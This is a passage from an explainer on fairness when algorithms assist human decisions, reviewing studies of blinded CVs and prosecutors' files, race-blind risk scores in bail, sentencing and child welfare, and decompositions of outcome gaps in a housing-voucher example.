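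The scores came from 189 women and 207 men, and the women did better on average. Across the population of test-takers, participants who received a pooled average still guessed that men had done better. When participants received separate averages for men and women, the difference between their guesses for the two groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An automated system would have shown the opposite pattern, because the pooled averages were equal for men and women and the separate averages were higher for women.

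These figures are weighted to match the real population, in which fewer women than men had degrees. The 24 profiles that participants saw were balanced on age and education. Without weighting, participants rated men and women about equally with pooled averages, but rated women higher with separate averages. Their guesses moved closer to the truth, since women did outperform men of similar age and education, but the difference between their ratings of men and women grew.

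Gillis and colleagues conclude that participants did not rate women lower than similar men. Participants missed that the link between education and performance differs by gender, with educated women, especially older ones, doing better than educated men. Missing this can produce a gap between the average guesses for men and women. Suppose participants guess 60% for any graduate and 50% for anyone else. If half the men but only 30% of the women have degrees, the average guess is 55% for men and 53% for women, even though no woman is rated below a man with the same profile.

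This weakens the experiment as support for the theorem. The theorem compares people who differ only in group, and the balanced sample matches that comparison more closely. In that sample, ratings were nearly equal with the blind information, and the aware information widened the difference in ratings, as the model predicts for people who underestimate a true difference. The narrowing appeared only in the weighted sample, where the sexes also differed in education. Gillis and colleagues say that explaining the full results would require a theory that covers more than comparisons of similar people.

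The experiment does support the simpler claim that separate averages raise guesses about women relative to guesses about men. Gillis and colleagues registered this as their main hypothesis in November 2022, before collecting the data, and guesses moved that way in both samples. Whether such a shift reduces disparity depends on where people's guesses started, and the starting point could be quite different in another task where the group that people underrate really does perform worse.

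*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* first appeared in 2021 and was last revised in September 2023. In the conference version of March 2023, Gillis and colleagues call the experiment "preliminary and incomplete". The abstract in the Max Planck Institute's *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2025), for a talk Gillis gave that June, is worded more confidently. It describes a model that covers preferences as well as beliefs, and presents the experiment as confirmation that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended effects.

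### When people choose between candidates

Hiring experiments are closer to real decisions, and they suggest that bias depends heavily on the job. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, recruited more than 4,900 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 professions and picked four to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned each profile's gender by changing names and pronouns, so men and women were equally qualified on average. Each set of eight was 25%, 50% or 75% female.

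An unbiased participant would pick women half the time from a balanced slate. These are some of the results, from about 100 participants for each profession. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the expected one if gender made no difference.

| Profession | Women in the real workforce | Women among those picked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57% | 60% | below 0.001 |
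| Nanny | 94% | 58% | below 0.001 |
| Urologist | 9% | 47% | 0.005 |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 45% | 0.013 |
| Software engineer | 19% | 53% | 0.460 |
| Plumber | 4% | 50% | 0.513 |

With 14 professions to test, one or two small p-values could easily arise by chance, and only the results for obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. These are also the two professions where changing the slate did not help. Participants, mostly the women, favoured female candidates whether the slate was a quarter or three quarters female, which Peng and colleagues call a persistent preference. Many participants explained that they expected a friend to want a female doctor for obstetric or gynaecological care.

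Such a preference is more like the fixed 4-point penalty than a mistaken belief. Showing participants accurate figures on male obstetricians' performance would probably change little, because few of them seemed to doubt the men's competence. Hiding the names and pronouns would have worked, because random assignment meant that nothing else in the profiles could reveal gender. But the experiment tested neither measure, and its participants were members of the public recommending someone to a friend, not employers hiring.

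Aggregate figures can also hide bias. In some professions, the overall choices looked even because male and female participants' opposite leanings cancelled out. A caseworker's bias would still affect that caseworker's clients, even if the office's decisions were balanced on average.

Recruiters who receive a score for each candidate may behave differently from people who receive a group average. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, describes an experiment with 500 technology recruiters, which is summarised in Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process*. The recruiters scored women lower than men when they could see gender. The gap disappeared when they could not see gender, or when they saw it together with an AI score.

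That last result seems to contradict the prediction that a biased person keeps her bias when she can see the group. The reason may be that the score told recruiters something about the individual that they could not judge themselves. In Phelps's formula, the group average gets less weight when the signal about a person is better. If a recruiter believes that two groups' averages differ by 10 points, two candidates with the same signal, one from each group, get estimates 5 points apart when the signal has half the weight, and 1 point apart when it has nine tenths. The example of Gillis and colleagues leaves this effect out, because everyone in it has the same features, so the prediction cannot distinguish between individuals.

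People may also follow a recommendation without weighing it against anything. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes a laboratory study of hiring in which participants showed little bias when they chose unaided, but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Someone who defers that much behaves almost like the automated system, for which a prediction that ignores the attribute does remove the disparity. But they will also pass on any bias the prediction contains.

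*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) looks at an earlier step, the candidate's decision to apply. In the experiment, 1,191 people in Britain wrote short job applications, and 600 others acted as employers and scored them from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the same applications. Candidates then chose whether to apply under four arrangements: a human evaluator alone, GPT-4o alone, a human who had seen GPT-4o's score, and GPT-4o with the human's score. Applying paid £16 to the top candidate in a group of four and nothing to the others, while staying out paid £4 for certain. The evaluator could see the gender of only half the candidates.

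Hiding gender made no detectable difference to who applied. Under the four arrangements, women's application rates were between 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points higher when gender was visible, and men's were between 2.0 and 4.7 points lower. The 95% confidence intervals all include zero, but they are wide. For women they run from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, so an effect large enough to matter is still possible. Replacing the human with GPT-4o had a clearer effect, reducing application rates from 33.4% to 28.8% among women and from 33.1% to 30.0% among men.

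The scores that Irlenbusch and colleagues collected hint at how evaluators treat candidates, which candidates' decisions to apply do not reveal. Averaged over evaluations with gender visible and with gender hidden, human evaluators working alone gave men and women almost the same score, about 6.7. GPT-4o gave men about 4.8 and women about 6.2. After seeing those scores, the same human evaluators gave men about 6.0 and women about 6.5. The women may have written better applications, and the differences between GPT-4o's scores for the less competitive women and for each group of men fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Still, the evaluators started with almost no gap between men and women, and they moved more than a third of the way towards GPT-4o's.

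## What do field studies of blinded files and race-blind scores show?

Agencies have tried two ways of keeping a protected attribute out of human decisions. Some hide the attribute from the decision-maker, as California prosecutors' offices now do on a large scale. Others provide a score computed without the attribute and let the decision-maker override the score, although the decision-maker can often see or infer the group of the person being judged.

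### Race-blind charging in California

Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022) has required prosecutors to consider twice whether to charge a suspect or drop the case. First, a prosecutor who does not know the suspect's race reads a redacted police report and decides whether the case should go ahead. The office then reviews the case with the unredacted report and all the other evidence. If the second review reverses the first decision, the office must record the reason and, with some exceptions, disclose it on request once the case is over. Offices may exempt certain cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence and gang crimes.

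The final decision is therefore not blind. At the second review, the decision-maker has everything the redaction removed available as side information, and the main restraint on using it is the duty to explain a reversal.

Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe and test bc2, their open-source redaction program, which half of the state's 58 counties use. Prosecutors put at least 119,030 cases through it in 2025. The program first converts the police report, which may be a scan, into plain text. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out an officer's narrative of the incident. In a second pass, it replaces anything that suggests race with a label such as "[Victim 3]", keeping the same label for the same person so that the prosecutor can follow who did what. A plain word list would make mistakes here, because "black" must be removed when it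 describes a suspect but not when it describes a car. The program then checks the result against the original and tries again if the model has altered too much of the remaining text.

The state requires offices to remove names, mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour. bc2 also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, landmarks, and hair and eye colour. Walia and colleagues tested it on police reports obtained through public records requests. Of 1,067 long narratives, 3.3% still contained something the state requires offices to remove, and 6.7% contained something on bc2's longer list. An early version had failed on 30.0%, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The true improvement may be smaller, since the developers measured it on the same reports they had used to find and fix errors.

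A perfectly redacted report can still reveal the arrestee's race. To measure this, Walia and colleagues trained models on 1,445 reports, each with a single arrestee whose race the police had recorded, to tell white from non-white arrestees within the same county. The last column of the table applies the total variation bound. If nobody could rank the reports by likely race better than the model did, a prosecutor using only the clues left in the reports could create an average gap of at most 2 × AUROC − 1 between the two groups.

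| What the reader can use | AUROC | Widest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 | 64 points |
| What the state's rules leave | 0.702 | 40 points |
| What bc2 leaves | 0.627 | 25 points |
| County demographics, alleged offence and the report's basic structure | 0.529 | 6 points |

The bottom row is a practical minimum, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged offence. Relative to that minimum, bc2 removes 43% of the racial signal that the state's rules leave in. About a third of the signal in the full report remains.

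This test used a language model's ratings rather than prosecutors' guesses. The model rated each report for clues such as clothing, vehicles and manner of speech, and the researchers dropped the ratings for anything a successful redaction would remove. A prosecutor with years of experience in one county might guess a suspect's race better or worse. Walia and colleagues also raise the possibility that where most suspects come from one group, a prosecutor may assume that every anonymous suspect does, and treat them all more harshly. That would close the gap in charging without making anyone better off.

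Much less is known about the effect on charging. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, report on a pilot in one large district attorney's office, where prosecutors completed a little over 400 blind reviews. Software picked the cases at random, but supervisors could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind review, so the comparison falls short of a randomised trial. These are the final charging rates, after prosecutors had seen the full file:

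| Suspect | With a blind review first | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

Taken at face value, the results show that blind review turned a 7-point difference against Black suspects into a 3-point difference in their favour, and widened the difference against Hispanic suspects from 2 points to 13. But the groups were small (the 95% interval for white suspects with a blind review runs from 45% to 64%), and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant effect after adjusting for the type of case and the prosecutor. They had not expected much effect, because the office's records for the previous six years showed that similar suspects of different races had been charged at similar rates, which left little bias to remove. The same may be true of other charging decisions. *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?* looks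 at grand jurors, who decide whether to prosecute felonies and see defendants' names but not their race. It found no discrimination in three tests based on how distinctively Black the names were.

The pilot also recorded what prosecutors decided before they saw the full file. They favoured charging in 68% of cases when blind but ultimately charged in 57%. They reversed 144 of the 416 preliminary decisions (35%), so a blind first decision does not determine the final one. Many of these reversals may have had nothing to do with race, because the full file included video and later reports.

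Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a controlled trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, with about 49,000 cases planned at five sites. Under its design, a computer assigns each case either to blind review followed by full review, or to the usual procedure. The main outcome is the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

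A null result might mean only that the effect was too small for the trial to detect. The planned sample gives an 81% chance of detecting an effect if prosecutors charge Black and Hispanic arrestees 2.75 points more often and blind review removes nine tenths of that difference. Nine tenths seems optimistic, because a third of the racial signal remains in the file and a second review follows with nothing hidden. The registered outcomes also stop at the charge, so the trial was not set up to compare convictions or sentences.

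Some offices have not started blind charging. When Walia and colleagues asked in early 2025, five counties said they were not complying and seven did not answer. San Francisco was one of two counties that had piloted the program, according to the Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction*. Its district attorney said in 2025 that the office could not yet launch it without about $1.4 million more for software and staff, the legal news service Law360 reported.

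### Anonymous CVs in France

A randomised trial in France found that anonymising CVs had the opposite of its intended effect. A 2006 law required anonymous job applications, but the government never enforced it, and in 2009 let firms try them voluntarily through the public employment service instead. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, randomly assigned participating firms to receive either ordinary CVs or CVs without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details.

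*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, covers a study of 1,268 candidates for 598 jobs. Firms interviewed minority candidates 2.4 percentage points less often than others when CVs were ordinary, and 13 points less often when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

Firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity mostly changed who got them. According to early figures reported by The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, the chance of an interview fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22 for people of foreign origin or from deprived areas, and rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6 for everyone else. The same researchers found that anonymity weakened the tendency of men to recruit men and of women to recruit women. Hiding everything at once therefore reduced same-sex favouritism but also removed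 favouritism that had been helping the disadvantaged group.

Part of the explanation is which firms took part. The 62% of invited firms that accepted had interviewed minority candidates more often, when using ordinary CVs, than the firms that declined. J-PAL reports that the volunteers also gave less weight to an interrupted work history when the candidate came from a minority. A year without work is weaker evidence of a candidate's ability where jobs are scarce. Suppose a recruiter therefore takes off only 3 points for such a year, instead of her usual 10, if the candidate lives in a suburb with few jobs. Without the address, she can't make this allowance and takes off 10 points for every year without work, so the candidates with the most interruptions lose the most.

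The experiment does not show how anonymity would work at the firms that declined to take part, which are the ones a compulsory law would mainly be aimed at. Results were more encouraging in Sweden, where *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (Åslund and Skans, 2012) compared parts of Gothenburg's city administration that did and did not adopt anonymous applications. Women and people of non-Western origin both became more likely to get an interview. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not. An interview reveals what the form concealed, so the gain can disappear when employers decide whom to hire.

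The French study followed candidates as far as hiring, but not how they fared in the job. In 2015 the government dropped the policy.

### Hiding a criminal record

"Ban the box" rules in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on the application form. These rules hide convictions rather than race, but Black men are more likely than white men to have a conviction, and employers still see the applicant's name.

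For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box rules took effect. They varied whether the name was distinctively Black or white and whether the applicant had a felony conviction. At employers that had been asking about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43% more afterward.

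To see how this can happen, suppose an employer calls back 12% of applicants who say they have no record and 6% of those who admit to one. Two applicants with clean records then have the same chance, whatever their race. Now take the question away. The employer thinks that 10% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have a record, and calls back in proportion:

white applicants: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 6% = 11.4%

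Black applicants: 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 6% = 9.6%

If the true figure for Black applicants were 25%, the employer would call back 10.5% of them, so exaggeration accounts for half of the new gap. Agan and Starr think such exaggeration best explains their results. The biased caseworker in Gillis and colleagues' model makes the same kind of mistake, but here the employer has lost information about the individual and relies instead on a belief about the group.

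In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) studied employment rather than callbacks, using a national household survey and the different dates on which places adopted the rules. They estimated that the rules reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. This finding is less certain than the one about callbacks. When Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the coding of the laws, they got a similar estimate from the same survey but no detectable effect in a second, much larger one.

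### The orchestra screen

The best-known success is the screen that hides musicians from the jury at orchestra auditions. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from eight American orchestras, covering about 7,000 musicians from the late 1950s to 1995. Orchestras had adopted screens at different times and for different rounds, so some musicians auditioned both with and without one. Some orchestras also laid a carpet so that the jury would not hear a woman's shoes, which removed side information that the screen left.

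Goldin and Rouse compared the same musicians in blind and open auditions. They estimated that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning the final round severalfold. People still often quote these figures, but the statistics behind them are weak. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman both pointed out how uncertain the estimates are. In the raw records, women did worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse explained this by suggesting that screens encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players. That is plausible, but it makes the result depend on the much smaller number of musicians who auditioned under both conditions. In the semi-finals, the estimated effect of the screen on women was negative. The paper acknowledges this and the large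 standard errors.

The records do not include how well the winners later played, so they cannot show whether juries with a screen chose better musicians. The study is consistent with a moderate benefit to women, but it does not support a figure such as 50%.

### Judges who may override a score

In the other arrangement, the official sees a score that omits race but still makes the final decision. Kentucky adopted this arrangement for bail in 2011. A new law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. They usually decided by telephone after a court officer described the case, so they might know a defendant's race without seeing the defendant.

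Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied several hundred thousand initial bail decisions from before and after the change. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, and the racial gap in bail terms grew. Part of the increase arose because judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The rest arose because judges in counties with more white residents adopted the new default more readily.

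Geography alone can create a racial gap in release rates even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose two counties both release half their defendants. After the reform, one releases 70% and the other 55%, regardless of race. If 80% of the state's white defendants but only 30% of its Black defendants are in the first county, the statewide release rates become 67% for white defendants and 59.5% for Black defendants. Neither race-blind scoring nor stopping individual judges from making biased exceptions would reduce this gap.

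The effect on detention is less clear. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional differences in trends. Bail terms don't fully determine detention, because a defendant may fail to pay a small sum or manage to pay a large one. Stevenson also found that more defendants missed court dates or committed crimes while awaiting trial, and that judges gradually moved back towards their old habits.

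Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing, partly to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences across the state before and after the scores' introduction. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But neither reoffending nor overall imprisonment fell, and racial disparities increased in the courts that appeared to use the scores most.

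The overrides in Virginia followed a clear pattern by age, not race. Young defendants get high scores because young people reoffend more, but judges were often lenient with them anyway, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides a score may be pursuing a legitimate aim that the score leaves out. The scores themselves can also add to a racial gap, since features such as employment and past convictions act as proxies for race. A wider gap after scores are introduced therefore does not prove that judges misused them.

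### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

The opposite result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county to report that a child may be in danger, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means opening an investigation. A tool shows the worker a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from county records without using race.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers. If the county had always followed the tool, it would have screened in Black children 20 percentage points more often than white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the difference was 9 points. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations, such as its reliance on a family's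 past contact with public services.

This result and Kentucky's conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Albright compared judges' decisions before and after they had a score, while Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers who had a score with a hypothetical in which the tool alone decided. Cheng and colleagues show that the workers reduced the tool's disparity, but the workers' disparity might have been smaller or larger without the tool.

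A smaller gap is also not necessarily better for the children. Whether the workers were right to set aside a high score depends on what would have happened to the child. The tool predicts whether the county will later remove the child from home, which is a poor measure of this because removal is another official decision and may be biased. Some independent evidence suggests that the workers' judgement was useful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one.

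*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, reports an online experiment in which participants judged from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. All participants saw the same recommendations, and some also saw highlighted words that had supposedly led to them. When the highlighted words were gendered, participants overrode more of the stereotyped recommendations, for example by calling more women professors, and the difference in error rates between men and women shrank. When the words looked relevant to the job, the difference grew. Participants did not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in either case. Overrides can narrow a gap simply because people distrust the tool, and the Allegheny figures on disparity do not rule that out.

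### Recruiters who search after an algorithm

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender from its recruiters. This case combines the two arrangements, because recruiters don't officially know the sensitive attribute and can ignore the algorithm's suggestions.

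For each vacancy, an algorithm lists 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter either looks through the list and then searches for more people, or skips it and searches from scratch. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

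| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top picks, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiter who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who looked at the list | 0.854 |

Among recruiters who looked at the list, the ratio was 0.791 for candidates they took from it and 0.876 for those they found afterwards. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiter and algorithm together do better than either alone.

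That claim is stronger than the data support. Recruiters chose when to look at the list, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, and the ratio varies widely between occupations. It was 0.37 for telecommunications and 3.19 for hairdressing and personal care. The algorithm's top picks were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list (0.710) than across all vacancies, which suggests that the jobs themselves differed. The mix of jobs could explain the small difference between 0.813 and 0.854.

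Like the decision gap, these ratios compare raw rates, and even unbiased recruiters would contact fewer women if employers advertised more jobs for electricians than for nurses. The comparison between recruiters and the algorithm is more convincing because both chose candidates for the same sort of vacancies. The recruiters' choices were clearly more even than the algorithm's. Jobindex has no data on who was hired, but vacancies with a more even balance of men and women drew about as many positive replies to recruiters as others did.

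### When the gap narrowed

Hiding an attribute can only remove an influence that the attribute was having. That may be why anonymous applications helped at the interview stage in Gothenburg, while blinding did little to change charging in the Californian pilot, where similar suspects already faced similar rates. In France, the firms that volunteered had been using names and addresses to give minority candidates the benefit of the doubt, so hiding those details removed an influence in the candidates' favour. Before blinding all its files, an agency can find out which groups its staff favour by blinding a random sample for a few months and comparing the decisions.

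The effect of blinding also depends on what stays visible. Ban-the-box rules hid applicants' criminal records but left race visible, so employers used race to guess who had a record. French recruiters could not see which group an applicant belonged to, but they could still see interrupted careers, which were harder to interpret without that information. Blinding must also last until the final decision. An orchestra can keep the screen up until the jury has chosen a winner, but recruiters eventually meet an anonymous applicant at the interview, and Californian prosecutors eventually read the full report.

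Letting people override a score can widen or narrow a gap. Overrides widened the gap in Kentucky, where judges made harsh exceptions more often for Black defendants, and narrowed the tool's gap in Allegheny County, where workers thought the tool was too hard on some families. The time available for each decision may partly explain the difference. Kentucky's judges decided during a short telephone call, while the Allegheny workers could look into a family's circumstances. At Jobindex, the ratio was closest to 1 at the stage where recruiters had considered candidates most carefully. But this is only a guess, because these places differ in many other ways and none of the studies varied the time available.

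## Why can outcomes stay unequal when decisions do not depend on the attribute?

Even if the housing agency's caseworkers grant vouchers to both groups at the same rate, landlords may still treat the groups differently, so some of the gap in outcomes may remain.

### The outcome gap in two terms

The law of total probability splits each group's rate of finding a home between families with a voucher and families without one:

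P(Y = 1 | S = s) = P(Y = 1 | H = 1, S = s) · P(H = 1 | S = s) + P(Y = 1 | H = 0, S = s) · P(H = 0 | S = s)

Assume that a voucher raises the chance of a home by the same amount, a, in both groups. The rate among families with a voucher is then the rate among refused families plus a. Since the shares granted and refused add up to 1, the equation simplifies to

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = P(Y = 1 | H = 0, S = s) + a · P(H = 1 | S = s)

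Subtracting the equation for S = 0 from the one for S = 1 gives a formula that Ravishankar and colleagues derive:

outcome gap = ac + b

The term c is the decision gap, and b is the difference in outcomes between the groups among families refused a voucher, P(Y = 1 | H = 0, S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | H = 0, S = 0). Making decisions independent of S sets c to zero, but b remains. Landlords who turn away families in group S = 1 contribute to b, as does anything else that makes it harder for those families to find a home without a voucher, such as having less money for a deposit.

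In the example below, a voucher adds 40 percentage points to any family's chance of finding a home.

| | S = 0 | S = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a home without a voucher | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Find a home with a voucher | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Receive a voucher | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Find a home overall | 50% | 32% | −18 |
| Find a home overall if 40% of each group receive a voucher | 46% | 36% | −10 |

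The decision gap accounts for 0.4 × (−20) = −8 points of the outcome gap, and b accounts for the other −10. Equal voucher rates therefore remove less than half of the outcome gap. If the groups are the same size, the agency hands out as many vouchers as before and as many families find homes, but some vouchers and homes move from one group to the other.

The formula holds for the recorded rates if the voucher adds the same amount in both groups. It can predict what will happen when the agency changes who gets vouchers only if a and b also stay the same. In a tight market they may change, because families with vouchers compete for the same few flats.

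### When the same voucher helps one group less

Now suppose that a voucher adds 40 points for families in S = 0 but only 25 for families in S = 1, because fewer landlords will accept it from them. With 40% of each group receiving one, 46% of families in S = 0 find a home and 30% of those in S = 1 do, a gap of −16. For any common voucher rate p, the gap is

outcome gap = b + p × (effect in S = 1 − effect in S = 0) = −10 − 15p

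The gap is −10 with no vouchers and −22 if 80% of each group receive one. A more generous programme widens the gap, although it leaves both groups better off.

To use a Housing Choice Voucher, the largest rental subsidy in the United States, a recipient has to find a home that is below a rent ceiling, passes an inspection and has a landlord willing to take part. Ellen, O'Regan and Strochak (2024), in *Housing Voucher Lease-Up Rates*, studied about 85,000 new recipients a year from 2015 to 2019 and estimated that 61% leased a home within six months. Black and Hispanic recipients were less likely than others in the same area to lease within 60 days, though the rates tended to even out by 180 days. If a voucher expires after 60 days, a recipient whose search takes longer can lose the subsidy before finding a home.

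Ellen and colleagues count only homes leased with a voucher, so a family refused a voucher cannot succeed by their measure. That makes b zero, and the whole difference in outcomes lies in the effect of the voucher. Their data do not establish the cause of this difference. They suspect that poor housing in historically Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods explains much of the difference, and they also mention possible discrimination by landlords.

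Other studies found no such difference. In *Rental Voucher Lease-Up Rates with Sarah Strochak*, an episode of the UCLA Housing Voice podcast, Strochak describes a national study published in 2001, which covered about 2,600 recipients and found no large differences by race. She also describes a Chicago study in which Black recipients succeeded more often than white ones, although about 91% of that sample was Black. *How Well Do Housing Vouchers Work for Black Families Experiencing Homelessness?* (Khadduri, Walton and Solari, 2021) found that, among families who had moved out of emergency shelters with priority access to vouchers, Black and white families used them at similarly high rates. An agency therefore can't assume that its vouchers help one group less.

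The size of any difference may also change with the market. According to NLIHC's *Success Rates in the Housing Choice Voucher Program Declined* (2025), an American housing coalition's summary of a New York University report, the share of voucher recipients who leased a home fell from 66% in 2018 to 57% in 2022. The median successful search lengthened from 59 days to 78. Because more than half of successful searches in 2022 took longer than 60 days, a 60-day deadline would do more harm than before. The harm may be greatest for a group that searches more slowly, but this is a guess because the summary has no figures by race.

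### When removing the attribute opens a gap

Removing the attribute can also make outcomes less equal. In the earlier case, where a voucher adds 40 points for everyone, suppose caseworkers have been granting vouchers to 30% of families in S = 0 and 55% of families in S = 1, perhaps to make up for how landlords behave. The decision gap is then +25 points, which contributes 0.4 × 25 = +10 points and cancels b, so 42% of families in each group find a home.

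The agency now removes S from the decision and grants vouchers to 42.5% of each group. The rate of finding a home rises to 47% in S = 0 and falls to 37% in S = 1. This would pass an audit of decisions alone, because the 25-point gap in decisions has disappeared. When Ravishankar and colleagues simulated outcomes of this kind for three standard datasets, the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues produced gaps of 5 to 11 points where there had been none.

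Removing S can widen the gap even when ac and b do not cancel exactly. The size of the gap changes from |ac + b| to |b|, which is an increase whenever ac and b have opposite signs and |ac| < 2|b|. In the example, the gap widens for any preference for S = 1 of less than 50 points. The agency may not know that the preference exists.

California's public universities made such a change in 1998, when Proposition 209 banned race-based affirmative action. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) linked the records of everyone who applied to the University of California from 1994 to 2002 to their later education and wages, and compared how outcomes changed for underrepresented minority applicants and for other applicants. After the ban, the minority applicants ended up at lower-quality colleges and fewer of them completed degrees.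 Their average wages in their twenties and thirties also fell, mainly because of a decline among Hispanic applicants.

This result depended on the sign of the decision effect. Some critics of affirmative action argue that students admitted with its help would do better at less selective colleges, a view called the "mismatch hypothesis". If they were right, a in the formula would be negative for these students, and ending the preference would have helped them. Bleemer found the reverse, but his study measures a decline in one group's outcomes and does not show that they had been equal to other groups' outcomes before the ban.

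### Four sources of an outcome gap

In the formula ac + b, a voucher has the same effect on every family. Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, drop that assumption. They define a voucher's effect on a family as the difference between the outcome the family would have with a voucher and the outcome it would have without one. This effect can vary within a group as well as between groups.

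For group s, let y be the rate of finding a home if nobody had a voucher, p the share of families who receive one, and t the average effect. Let k be the covariance, within the group, between receiving a voucher and gaining from it. It is positive if vouchers tend to go to the families they would help most, and zero if the agency draws lots. The group's actual rate of finding a home is

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = y + pt + k

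because vouchers add the average of "receives one" times "effect", and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Subtracting one group from the other and rearranging gives four components:

outcome gap = (y₁ − y₀) + t₁(p₁ − p₀) + p₀(t₁ − t₀) + (k₁ − k₀)

For example, take the original voucher rates of 50% in S = 0 and 30% in S = 1, and suppose the average effect of a voucher is 40 points in S = 0 and 25 in S = 1. Suppose that in S = 0 a voucher adds 60 points for half the families and 20 for the rest. The caseworker knows these families' circumstances well and grants vouchers to 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, so k is 4 points. She knows less about families in S = 1, so her choices among them are unrelated to how much they would gain.

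| Component | Meaning for families in S = 1 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, y₁ − y₀ | They would find fewer homes if nobody had a voucher | −10 |
| Prevalence, t₁(p₁ − p₀) | They receive fewer vouchers | −5 |
| Effect, p₀(t₁ − t₀) | A voucher helps them less on average | −7.5 |
| Selection, k₁ − k₀ | Their vouchers are less well targeted | −4 |
| Total | | −26.5 |

Equal voucher rates remove only the part of the outcome gap due to prevalence. If the agency raises the rate in S = 1 to 50% but still chooses those families without regard to what they would gain, the gap is −21.5. Selection is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the decision gap. It was the problem when vouchers went to the wrong families in S = 1 because the scores were learned from old decisions.

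Older methods also leave out selection. The Kitagawa–Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, the one economists use most, fits a separate regression to each group and normally assumes that the decision has the same effect on everyone in that group.

Yu and Elwert explain their components as a sequence of interventions. In the example, the agency first keeps each group's voucher rate but allocates vouchers by lottery within each group, which removes the selection component and changes the gap from −26.5 to −22.5. It then raises the rate in S = 1 to match S = 0, which removes the prevalence component and brings the gap to −17.5. Finally it abolishes vouchers, which removes the effect component and leaves the baseline gap of −10.

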